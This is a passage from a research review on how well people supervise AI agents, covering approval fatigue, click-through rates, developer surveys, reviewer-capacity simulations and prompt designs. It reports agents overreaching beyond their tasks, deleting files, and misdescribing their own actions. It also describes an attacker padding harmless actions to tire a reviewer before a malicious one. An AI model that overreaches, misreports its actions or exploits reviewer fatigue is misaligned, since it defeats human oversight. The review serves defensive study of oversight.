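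The practitioners interviewed by Salerno and colleagues gave examples of all four. One had worried about permissions at first, but the requests were so similar that "after that, I stopped caring". Another found it exhausting to read each request before answering. Three paid less attention when the agent worked in a controlled environment, which is reasonable if the environment does limit the damage. One approved an action and then saw the agent do something unexpected. Deadlines also played a part. One interviewee often approved requests without much thought because they were rushing to deliver something.

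### Browser warnings and the 90% claim

Much of the older evidence comes from the warnings web browsers show before opening a suspicious site. A common claim is that over 90% of people click through these warnings, and Wang and colleagues wrote that the vast majority of users ignored the early ones.

Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, checked this pessimism against real browsing. They examined responses to 25.4 million warnings, mostly from May and June 2013, using statistics that some Chrome and Firefox users agree to share. The warnings covered malware (the site may infect the computer), phishing (the site tries to trick visitors, for example into giving up a password) and SSL errors (the browser cannot verify the site's identity). The table gives the share of warnings after which people continued to the site.

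| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL error | 33.0% | 70.2% |

All of these rates are well below 90%, and people heeded most of the malware and phishing warnings. The participants had volunteered to share their data, and Akhawe and Felt thought that volunteers might be less concerned about privacy and more inclined to dismiss warnings than other users. If so, the rates for all users would be even lower.

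In some of the earlier laboratory research that Akhawe and Felt review, 90% or more of participants did continue past a warning. In 2009, Sunshine and colleagues asked 100 people to look up information online and showed them an SSL warning on the way. On a bank's site, 90% of those using Firefox 2 or Internet Explorer 7 continued, but only 55% of those using Firefox 3, which had a redesigned warning, did so. On a university library's site, everyone using Internet Explorer 7 continued.

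The laboratory setting probably raised these figures. When Sotirakopoulos and colleagues repeated the experiment, more than 40% of their participants said the setting had influenced them to continue, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. In a study by Schechter and colleagues, some participants logged in to a bank with their own passwords, while others played a role and used fake ones. Of all 57 participants, 53% clicked through, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. The 90% figure therefore comes from artificial conditions and from particular warnings that have since been replaced.

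A click-through rate also depends on how often the software repeats a warning. By default, Firefox saved a person's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who turns back from one site but visits another nine times. Her click-through rate would be 50% in Firefox, where she sees two warnings, and 90% in Chrome, where she sees ten. Approval rates for agents have the same problem. If a developer clicks "don't ask again", her later uses of that command are not counted as approvals, but they would be if she kept approving it at each prompt.

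Malware and phishing warnings were almost always correct, whereas an SSL error often meant only that a site's owner had misconfigured it. People continued more often after SSL errors, which fits the idea that they were making a reasonable bet. In Chrome they also distinguished between kinds of SSL error, continuing 81.8% of the time when the browser did not recognise the issuer of a site's certificate and 57.4% when the certificate had expired. But Akhawe and Felt could not tell whether a person who continued had read the warning and judged it a false alarm, or had not read it at all.

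The researchers also found signs that people pay less attention to frequent warnings, and suggested that Chrome's repeated questions might have contributed to its higher click-through rate. CRN's *Google Chrome Users May Suffer From Attack Warning Fatigue* reports that they advised designers to limit the number of warnings people see. Technical skill did not seem to make people more careful. Users of Linux or early test versions of the browsers, who tend to be more technical, often clicked through at higher rates than other users. This suggests that programmers, the heaviest users of agents, may not review approval requests more carefully than other people.

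In Salerno and colleagues' summary, studies of Android permissions found that users paid limited attention to permission requests and had a limited understanding of them. Showing fewer requests may help people who don't look at them, but people who read a request without understanding it need a different one.

Approval prompts for agents resemble SSL warnings more than malware warnings, because most of them concern harmless steps. They also appear far more often than either. The low click-through rates for malware warnings show that people can take a warning seriously when it is rare and nearly always right, but step-by-step approval does not meet those conditions.

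### What a 93% approval rate shows

Anthropic reported a 93% approval rate for Claude Code in the engineering post that introduced the design of auto mode. In August 2026, it reported a rate of 97% and took this as a sign that many users click through requests by reflex, but neither rate is enough to show that.

A user who reads approval requests carefully and one who doesn't read them can have the same approval rate. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, and the user approves 93% and refuses the other 70. If she reads well, her refusals can include all 10 harmful requests. If she refuses 70 at random without reading, she will stop 0.7 harmful requests on average, and there is about an even chance that she will stop none (0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.48). At a 97% approval rate, a careful reader could still stop all 10, because she would refuse 30 requests.

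The rise from 93% to 97% doesn't show that people became less careful either, because the agent's users and the models behind it changed during those months. Better models should propose fewer steps that people would want to refuse.

Users also choose which prompts they see. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. In all, 62% had turned prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. If people mostly exempt commands they consider safe, the remaining prompts should be riskier than average, which makes a 97% approval rate among them more worrying. But many of the rules were far too broad to exempt only safe commands.

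Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so they are evidently willing to push back. A plan is easier to evaluate because it describes the work in ordinary language and appears before the agent has done any of it. The difference in rejection rates supports the view that individual requests are hard to understand or rarely worth reading. It doesn't show that people catch more harm in plans, since they may reject a plan to change a detail, and a plan has many more details to disagree with than a single command.

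To measure attention properly, researchers need to know which requests were harmful, as Anthropic did in its test with planted commands. The paid testers' refusal rate of about 14% is much stronger evidence of poor review than the approval rate.

### What developers report about their own reading

In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 107 practitioners answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. Some look only at part of a request, such as the file it names (31.8%) or the command or title (25.2%). A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time.

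These answers may well be too favourable. In the same survey, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, considerably more than said they read requests carefully. Habituation also consists partly of not noticing things, so people may be unaware of their own.

The respondents said they adjust their reading to the risk. Of them, 76.6% said they check requests more carefully when approval would let the agent write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. If that is accurate, people often choose which requests to approve quickly, and they could approve most requests while still closely reading the few that matter.

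*From Delegation to Action Approval* reports a survey of 203 developers, 64% of whom often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. For individual types of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords, keys or other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services.

Developers who reviewed code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. However, developers who inspected the exact lines an agent had changed were less likely to skip close review of destructive commands, changes to live systems and access to secret or personal data. The survey's interpretation is that seeing the changes may give people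 something concrete to check, but the same people may also be careful about both code changes and approvals.

Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more incidents and click through more prompts. Developers of safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, also reported more unreviewed approvals than others for six of the seven types of action.

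This does not fit well with the theory of the reasonable bet, which predicts that people read more closely when more is at stake. Other protections, such as a test system that keeps the agent away from the live one, could explain it, but the survey found no sign that developers who gave their agents more autonomy added safeguards to compensate. The survey also gives little support to training that only informs people about risks, since most respondents were already very concerned about them.

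### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions used it in over 40%. The data predate auto mode, so no second model was checking the commands in the person's place.

More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change of strategy, from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary.

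That is plausible, but there are other possible explanations for the figures. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so part of the increase in auto-approve may reflect people finding a setting they already wanted. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. The most experienced group is also unusual in how often it used Claude Code. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day or more.

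Interruptions are not necessarily a safety check either. The most common reason for interrupting was to give the agent missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but an interruption cannot stop a step that has already finished. For example, a developer who sees `git push origin --delete` in the output may be too late to stop it from deleting a remote branch.

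There is also evidence that people supervise agents less when they have reason to. Among Anthropic employees, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled. People who check a better agent less often may be judging it correctly. However, task success is a poor guide to rare accidents, since an agent can fix a login test and still delete the wrong branches.

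### Evidence on attention over time

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers comes closest to measuring changes in people's attention to an agent's prompts. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts.

Habituation and tiredness could each explain the decline, and this experiment cannot separate them. Researchers could do so by giving some testers a break after 50 prompts and changing the appearance of the prompts for others. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Those who had answered 50 prompts before the command appeared may have been faster and less careful from the start.

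Testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even before many prompts had accumulated. If everyone had stayed as alert as the early group, the overall refusal rate would have been about 17% instead of 13.6%, so fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the misses. The testers might have grown used to approval requests in earlier work with agents, found the commands hard to judge, or correctly assumed that nothing in a test environment could hurt them.

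*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed the same people for longer, but it studied code review, not permission prompts. It compared each person's earlier reviews with their later ones for 400 people who had each reviewed at least 10 agent-written pull requests in public GitHub projects. The data covered 11,429 reviews over about seven months.

The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews that asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less so and the rest did not change. Comments on specific lines also fell, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of a reviewer's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

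Three other findings help to narrow down the cause:

- Agents' later pull requests were no smaller than earlier ones, so the work had not obviously become easier to approve.
- Approval of code written by people in the same projects fell over the same period, from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.
- The typical wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. This counts the time since the agent submitted the code, so it probably reflects longer queues and not longer reading.

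Yu and colleagues consider habituation under a growing workload the best explanation, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also had the largest drop in comments. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a reviewer who approves code has less to comment on than one who asks for changes. Comments would therefore fall as approvals rose even if reviewers read as closely as before.

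The agents may also have improved. All four main agents in the study received updates in 2025, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality. They tried to separate experience from the passage of time by fitting a statistical model for each reviewer, and found that experience predicted approval better than the date did. But a reviewer's experience grows over time, and the typical reviewer contributed only 17 reviews, which is very little data for telling the two apart. The study shows that people approve more of an agent's work as they review more of it. Whether they are wrong to do so depends on how many of the approved changes later caused problems.

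These reviewers approved well under half of what they looked at, while users of Claude Code approve nearly all permission requests. The figures aren't directly comparable, since a code reviewer can leave a comment instead of approving, but they suggest that people don't approve everything an agent produces. Code reviewers can read finished code at their own pace, and they expect to find things in it to discuss.

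### What the file-damage reports show

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, and user review was a contributing cause in 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had turned on automatic approval, so there was no prompt to read. In 31, the prompt gave too little information. These two groups overlap by six and account for all 105 reports. Zhong and colleagues have no separate category for users who approved a clear prompt without reading it.

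The reports are therefore better evidence of prompts that are hard to understand, and of people no longer being asked, than of people paying less attention. In one example, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file. The prompt showed a chain of commands that tested whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for the result. The user could approve it and choose never to be asked about `sed -i` again, although that command can rewrite any file the agent can change. Short prompts, such as one for `python3 setup.py`, can be just as uninformative.

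A user of the coding agent Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that it could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. People who turn off protection also stop seeing approval prompts they would have read, and a study of whether people read prompts would miss this effect.

The reports cannot show how often approval requests prevent damage, because a person who reads a request, sees that the action would erase her files and refuses it has no damage to report.

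### A simulation of a tiring reviewer

If people have limited attention, software that asks them to approve every step uses some of it on harmless ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) uses a simulation to work out when asking more often reduces safety for this reason.

Turan labelled 125 actions a coding agent might take, many of them deliberately ambiguous or disguised, and classed 83 as dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. Software scores the risk of each action and sends those above a chosen threshold to a simulated reviewer. The rest run without review.

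The reviewer's reliability is the chance that she stops a dangerous action when it reaches her. It depends on *n*, the number of requests she has handled so far:

r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

*C* is the reviewer's capacity, the number of requests she can review before she starts to tire. Up to that point she stops every dangerous action. Each further request lowers her reliability by two percentage points until it reaches 20%, where it stays.

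Take a capacity of 25. At the 45th request, her reliability is 1 − 0.02 × 20 = 60%, and from the 65th onwards it is 20%. If the software asks about all 125 actions and the dangerous ones are evenly spread, she misses none in the first 25 requests, an average of 41% in the next 40 and 80% in the last 60. The overall miss rate is:

(25 × 0 + 40 × 0.41 + 60 × 0.8) ÷ 125 ≈ 52%

Turan's simulation gives 57%, presumably because the dangerous actions in it are not evenly spread.

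If the software asks only about the 64% of actions with the highest scores, she gets 80 requests and handles only 15 of them after her reliability has reached its minimum. The same method gives a miss rate of about 36% for the dangerous actions she sees. Some dangerous actions score too low to reach her, and all of those get through. In Turan's simulation, the two kinds of miss add up to 42% of dangerous actions, the lowest total at any threshold. That is about 35 of the 83, compared with 47 when the software asks about everything.

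With a capacity of 50, the best share of actions to ask about rises to 72%, and 22% of dangerous actions get through instead of 39%. In each case it is best to ask about most actions, partly because Turan chose such hard ones. The best share would probably be much lower for an ordinary session full of test runs.

An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. Suppose 50 harmless actions come first. If the software asks about 88% of them, the reviewer has answered 44 requests before she sees the malicious one, and she approves it 40% of the time. If the software asks about only 26%, she has answered 13 and is not yet fatigued. The attacker would then need roughly 100 harmless actions to start making her less reliable.

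The simulation assumes that reviewers tire and uses no data from real people. Turan acknowledges that the result follows from this assumption and that only a study of real reviewers could show how their reliability declines. If reliability fell only slightly, asking for approval of every action would be safest, because reviewers have a chance of stopping a dangerous action only if they are asked about it. The formula also has no term for rest, so simulated reviewers do not recover during breaks.

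The least realistic assumption may be that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes. Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even near the start of a session, so sending reviewers like these fewer approval requests would prevent only the later decline in their accuracy.

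## Whether attentive reviewers catch harmful actions

Fatigue during a session explains only a small part of what Anthropic's paid testers missed. Other researchers have run experiments, most lasting an hour or less, to study what people catch. How much reviewers catch depends heavily on what they can see, but they also miss problems when they have all the necessary information.

### Approving actions that go beyond the task

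*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* describes an August 2026 experiment with 113 US adults who did not work in software. They spent about 11 minutes supervising a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The tasks required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions. All participants saw the same plain descriptions of the actions, including any recipient, amount or data involved, so they did not have to interpret commands.

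One group decided on all 18 actions. In the group with automatic review, the language model allowed only harmless actions, so people still had to decide on all seven cases of overreach. The 35 people who wrote rules chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. They received prompts only where they chose "ask".

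People who had to decide on every action approved 96 of 238 overreaching actions (40.3%). The table shows how often people in each group approved an action when a prompt appeared.

| Overreaching action | Asked about everything | Automatic review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
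| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. An action counted as overreach if the assigned tasks did not require it, even if the participant was happy for the assistant to do it. Almost everyone allowed the call to the airport, perhaps because it seemed helpful. Without that call, the approval rate in the first group falls to 66 of 204, or 32%.

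However, people also approved actions they had said they didn't want. Before the simulated day began, participants said how an assistant should handle several of the same actions. In the group that wrote rules, participants who had answered "never" for an action were later prompted about it in 56 cases, and they approved it in 24. The money and messages were imaginary, so people might be more careful with their own.

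Automatic review removed eight harmless prompts, but the people in that group were no better at refusing the overreach that remained. This is only weak evidence against the idea that fewer prompts lead to better decisions, because 18 prompts in 11 minutes would not exhaust most people's attention.

### Why people's own rules gave less protection

People who wrote rules blocked 39.6% of the overreach, compared with 59.6% for those who decided on every action and 53.9% for those with automatic review. After statistical adjustment, people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who decided on every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than those with automatic review, but this difference was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

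Of the 140 rules, 16 were "never", 10 were "allow" and 114 were "ask", which left the decision until the action came up. The "never" rules blocked 31 overreaching actions and the "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 overreaching actions led to prompts, and people approved 133 of them.

This approval rate of 66.8% is not directly comparable with the first group's 40.3%, so the difference does not show that writing rules made people careless. People who chose "never" for private information received no prompts about it, although they would probably have refused them. The remaining prompts therefore came disproportionately from people and categories with looser limits. The groups also differed in how many prompts they saw and when they made their decisions. The researcher later recruited more people for the rules group alone, so not all participants were randomly assigned. The researcher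 preregistered the comparison of how much overreach each design blocked, but added the comparison of approval rates later as an exploratory analysis.

The missing prompts do not explain the whole gap. If people had been asked about every action, and had refused those their "never" rules blocked and approved those their "allow" rules let through, they would have approved 148 of 245 overreaching actions (60.4%), still 20 points more than the first group. The later recruitment does not seem to explain the gap either. Among people recruited earlier, the rules still blocked 25.0 points less than asking about everything, although only 16 of them had written rules. The experiment does not show why people approved more after writing rules.

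These results are evidence against rules that postpone the decision, but not against firm limits. Every private-data action in the simulated day was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked all of it without stopping any necessary work. Only 10 of 35 people chose that rule, while 23 chose "ask". People in all three groups reported a high sense of control, so feeling in control did not reliably indicate how much overreach they had blocked.

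### Giving reviewers the facts they need

A reviewer may not be able to judge an action from its description alone, as with the supplier invoices. Hossain and colleagues proposed a prompt that shows the user's restriction and the combined consequence of the agent's steps, and tested it on 80 unpaid volunteers. Each volunteer made 12 decisions in about 20 minutes, and half of the requests were unsafe. Each saw one of four kinds of prompt, with 20 people per kind.

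| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's restriction and a log of earlier steps as well | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 seconds |
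| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 seconds |

Compared with the short description, the most developed prompt led people to refuse 37 more unsafe requests and only seven more harmless ones. They had evidently become better at telling the two apart, not just more likely to refuse.

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The final step only rearranged them, and its benefit is uncertain. After adjustment, it reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. People who saw the rearranged facts decided about five seconds faster and answered 81.7% of questions about the situation correctly, compared with 76.7% for people who saw the log. The difference in correct answers could also be due to chance.

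The rearranged prompt did not help when the violation depended on several linked steps. People approved seven of 30 such requests with each design. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain a consequence that passes through several files, and that a diagram might work better.

Ordinary use would also differ from the experiment because very few requests would be harmful. If one request in 100 were harmful and people kept refusing at the rates measured with the best prompt, they would refuse about 18 harmless requests for every harmful one. They would probably become more lenient and then miss more harmful requests. The researchers did not preregister their analysis and call for further experiments in which harmful requests are rarer.

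This kind of prompt also depends on software finding the consequence. In a separate test without human reviewers, the monitoring software identified 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and reported too little evidence to judge the other six. A reviewer who relied on its summary might be less likely to notice a missed violation than one without a summary, but no reviewer in the experiment saw an incorrect summary.

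### Generating the prompt from the action

Additional facts help only if they are accurate, and an agent may describe its own action inaccurately. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, propose generating the approval prompt from the action itself. They borrow the idea from European payment rules, which tie a payer's confirmation code to the amount and recipient that the payer sees.

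Their system works in five steps:

1. The agent sends its proposed action to a separate program that it cannot control.
2. The program converts the action to a standard form, with full file locations and every recipient listed.
3. It creates an approval card from that form. If the agent's own explanation appears at all, it is in a closed box labelled as untrusted.
4. The user approves the card on a phone, which digitally signs a code derived from the exact action.
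5. The program carries out the stored action once, so the agent cannot change it after the user has agreed.

Kodathala and colleagues used a formal proof tool to show that only the approved action can run, and only once per approval. The proof assumes, among other things, that the user decides from the card and not from the agent's explanation.

In a test of whether the card helps a reviewer, 15 language models judged 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones. The models refused 30% of the harmful requests when they saw only the agent's description and 98% when they saw the card. Some harmful and harmless requests had identical descriptions, so no reviewer could have told them apart from the descriptions alone.

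The models refused 16% of the harmless requests from the card and none from the description. In most of those refusals (88 of 103), the model objected to dummy text the researchers had used in place of a real message or document. Without those cases, the rate would have been about 2%.

No people took part in these tests. The results show that the card contains the evidence a reviewer needs, but a hurried person may not read it as thoroughly as a language model does. In a simulation, Kodathala and colleagues also tested an approver who believed the agent's explanation whenever it was visible. The card protected this approver from false explanations only after the researchers removed the explanation from it. They found no measurable benefit from using a phone instead of a trusted prompt on the agent's own computer, but none of their tests involved an attacker who controlled that computer's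 display.

A card can be accurate without showing everything an action will cause, as with `cargo build`. The reviewer still has to decide whether she wants the action.

### Reorganising the agent's record

A reviewer with the full record of an agent's work must still find the error in it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried to make this easier in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. All three used Magentic-UI, an experimental web-browsing agent.

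In the first study, participants supervised the agent while it worked. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common error was that the agent estimated the price for a child because it could not find it. The agent did this with six participants, and only three of them noticed.

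The second study compared three ways of summarising finished work: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People recognised 39% of the wrong answers as wrong with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the checklist. Each design was tested on different tasks, which may account for some of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this, because it shows a sensible sequence of steps without showing whether the agent carried each one out correctly.

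In the third study, the researchers added the checklist to the full record and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this design and four with the original record. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants had about five minutes for each one.

| | Original record | Redesigned record |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
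| Average time when people correctly identified a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The published averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each design, so the two additional correct judgments came from people rejecting fewer right answers. The estimates are imprecise because there were so few participants. The interval for the time saved includes zero, and the interval for the increase in confidence barely excludes it.

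The checklist's green ticks may have caused the added confidence. The researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's own account, so any requirement the agent wrongly reported meeting still got a tick. Prompts written by the agent have the same weakness. Participants could also open a browser and do the task themselves, and many did, which may have reduced the difference between the designs.

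### Checking the wrong thing

People can also miss an error because they don't know what to check. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people who knew some Python six short programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed the supplied tests in another two. In the last two, it contained a silent defect, an error that the tests did not detect. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

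Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). They made at least one additional check in 65 of the 71 cases, so most of the failures occurred even though people had looked at the code. The table shows how far each review got.

| How the review ended | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied tests alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as running the supplied example again | 23 |
| Checked a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
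| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In one task, the code had to add up a customer's charges and subtract any refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. Unlike a test with a cancelled charge, a test with a charge and an equal refund would expose the error, because the total should be zero. A reviewer would run this test only after realising that refunds might be a problem. Some participants asked the agent to check its own work or write the tests, but this did not ensure that anyone had thought about what could go wrong.

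People were usually confident even when they missed the defect, rating their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 failures (79%). The time they spent was more informative. They averaged 10.8 minutes when they fixed the defect and 5.8 when they did not, though some of the extra time presumably went into the repair itself.

After three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had been correct. They then fixed 18 of 35 silent defects in the second half, compared with 10 of 36 in the first. They made additional checks about as often as before, but chose and interpreted them better. Practice could also have helped.

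An obvious failure may make people more careful only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task in which the supplied tests had failed, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so the result is tentative, but it suggests that organisations that plant errors to keep reviewers alert might have to do so often.

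The overall success rate depends greatly on the defects Dissanayake and colleagues chose. People fixed 75% of the defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest. Some participants also said they put in less effort because the tasks did not seem important.

### Noticing problems while the agent works

Without an approval prompt to alert them to a decision, people working alongside an agent first have to notice that something is wrong. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do everyday and professional tasks with AI assistants that the researchers had secretly compromised. After sessions of about 40 minutes, participants answered an open question about whether they had noticed anything unusual.

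Among people who saw a single warning at the start, only 8.6% answered "yes" or "unsure" when asked whether they had noticed anything unusual. The figure was 20.0% for those who saw a reminder beside every reply. Even among those whose work stopped for an alert when the assistant produced something suspicious, it was only 25.0%. Li and colleagues conclude that warnings should interrupt people and make it easy to check the problem. The comparison between warnings is less certain because one part of the paper gives about 100 people per warning, while another gives 183, 60 and 60.

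*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) examined websites designed to steer people into choices they might not otherwise make. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for these designs when they supervised an agent. But they had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its on-screen actions, so they sometimes noticed less.

It may be easier to prevent a bad action than to catch one in progress. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people use agents on live websites under four oversight strategies, which differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and in how closely the person was involved. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not improve people's success at stopping such actions once they appeared as much. Interviews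 and other comments suggested that, to intervene, people needed to recognise when their judgment was called for as well as have the controls to act.

Agreeing on a plan can still reduce harm even if it doesn't make the user any better at catching harmful actions. Suppose an agent attempts ten harmful actions and its user misses six of them. If agreeing on a plan halves the number of attempts and she still misses 60%, only three harmful actions go through.

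Some actions still need checking after a reviewer has approved the plan. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a later action. A developer might approve "delete merged branches" and never see that the agent's deletion list includes an unmerged one.

### Which failures better information would prevent

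In the experiment with four prompts, missing information seems to have caused about two fifths of the mistakes. People approved 66 unsafe requests when they saw only a short description, and adding the relevant facts prevented 27 of those approvals. Organising the facts around the consequence may have prevented another ten, leaving 29. These proportions are approximate because different people saw each prompt.

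Reviewers cannot catch a mistake by paying closer attention when the approval prompt leaves out the recipient, the contents of a file or a restriction the user set earlier. Catching these mistakes requires a better prompt, ideally one that software builds from a trustworthy record of the agent's actions.

In other cases, the information is available but the reviewer has to look for it. In 34 of the 43 failures in the programming experiment, for example, people never ran a test or examined the code in a way that revealed the defect. Most had already made additional checks, so telling them to be careful would probably not have been enough. They needed to know which requirement they had not tested.

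Reviewers can fail even when the evidence is in front of them. In five reviews in the programming experiment, the participant turned up evidence of the defect but did not recognise it. People judging the web agent's answers accepted errors because the process looked reasonable. In the overreach experiment, people read a request from the assistant to look at their private messages, which none of their tasks required, and about a third of those who decided on every action approved it.

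Software can sometimes act on the same evidence more reliably than a reviewer. When Hossain and colleagues let their monitor block actions instead of informing a reviewer, two agents carried out unsafe actions in 13 of 240 test runs, compared with 110 of 240 without the monitor. They still completed 206 of 240 harmless tasks, down from 214. In these tests, the monitor had a clear restriction and a complete record of the agent's actions. With an incomplete record, it detected fewer violations and blocked more harmless work.

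## How far laypeople follow algorithmic suggestions

People who approve a harmful step with the evidence in front of them may be deferring to the machine that proposed it. Psychologists studied how people treat algorithmic advice long before language models existed, and their two best-known findings seem to conflict. In algorithm appreciation, people give advice more weight when they think it comes from an algorithm rather than a person. In algorithm aversion, people avoid an algorithm, typically after seeing it err, even when it outperforms the alternative.

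### Weight of advice

To measure how far people follow advice, researchers ask a question, show some advice, and let people answer again. The weight of advice is the change in the answer divided by the gap between the advice and the first answer:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

If someone first guesses 100, receives advice of 140 and settles on 120, the weight is 20 ÷ 40 = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely.

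When advice comes from one randomly chosen person, people would generally be most accurate if they averaged it with their own guess, giving the advice a weight of 0.5. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports that people typically move only 30–35% of the way toward the advice, because they trust their own judgment too much. Someone who prefers her own estimate to an algorithm's may therefore be overconfident without particularly distrusting algorithms. To distinguish overconfidence from distrust of algorithms, researchers have to compare how people respond to advice from an algorithm and advice from other people.

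### The same advice under two labels

Logg and colleagues gave everyone in an experiment the same numerical advice, but told some that it came from people and others that it came from an algorithm. In the first three experiments both descriptions were true, because the advice was an average of earlier participants' answers and averaging is a simple algorithm. The table shows the average weight participants gave to the advice.

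| Experiment | Task | People | "From people" | "From an algorithm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 1B | Predict the chart positions of ten songs | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| 1C | Predict how someone would rate a possible date | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 2 | Guess the weight in the same photograph | 102 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

In Experiment 1A the advice was 163 pounds and the true weight was 164. Someone who first guessed 143 and moved toward the advice by the average proportion would end at 149 if she thought the advice came from people, and at 152 if she thought it came from an algorithm. The algorithm label would make her more accurate, but she would still be 12 pounds off, even though the advice was off by only one. Confidence rose by about nine points out of 100 when the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm, and by about four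 and a half when it was labeled as coming from people.

Experiment 2 also had a third group of 52 people, who chose their adviser. Of these, 39 (75%) preferred the algorithm to another participant.

The participants knew almost nothing about how the algorithm worked, but most had a reasonable idea of what the word "algorithm" means. Older people used its advice as much as younger people did. In Experiment 1A, people who were better with numbers gave its advice more weight.

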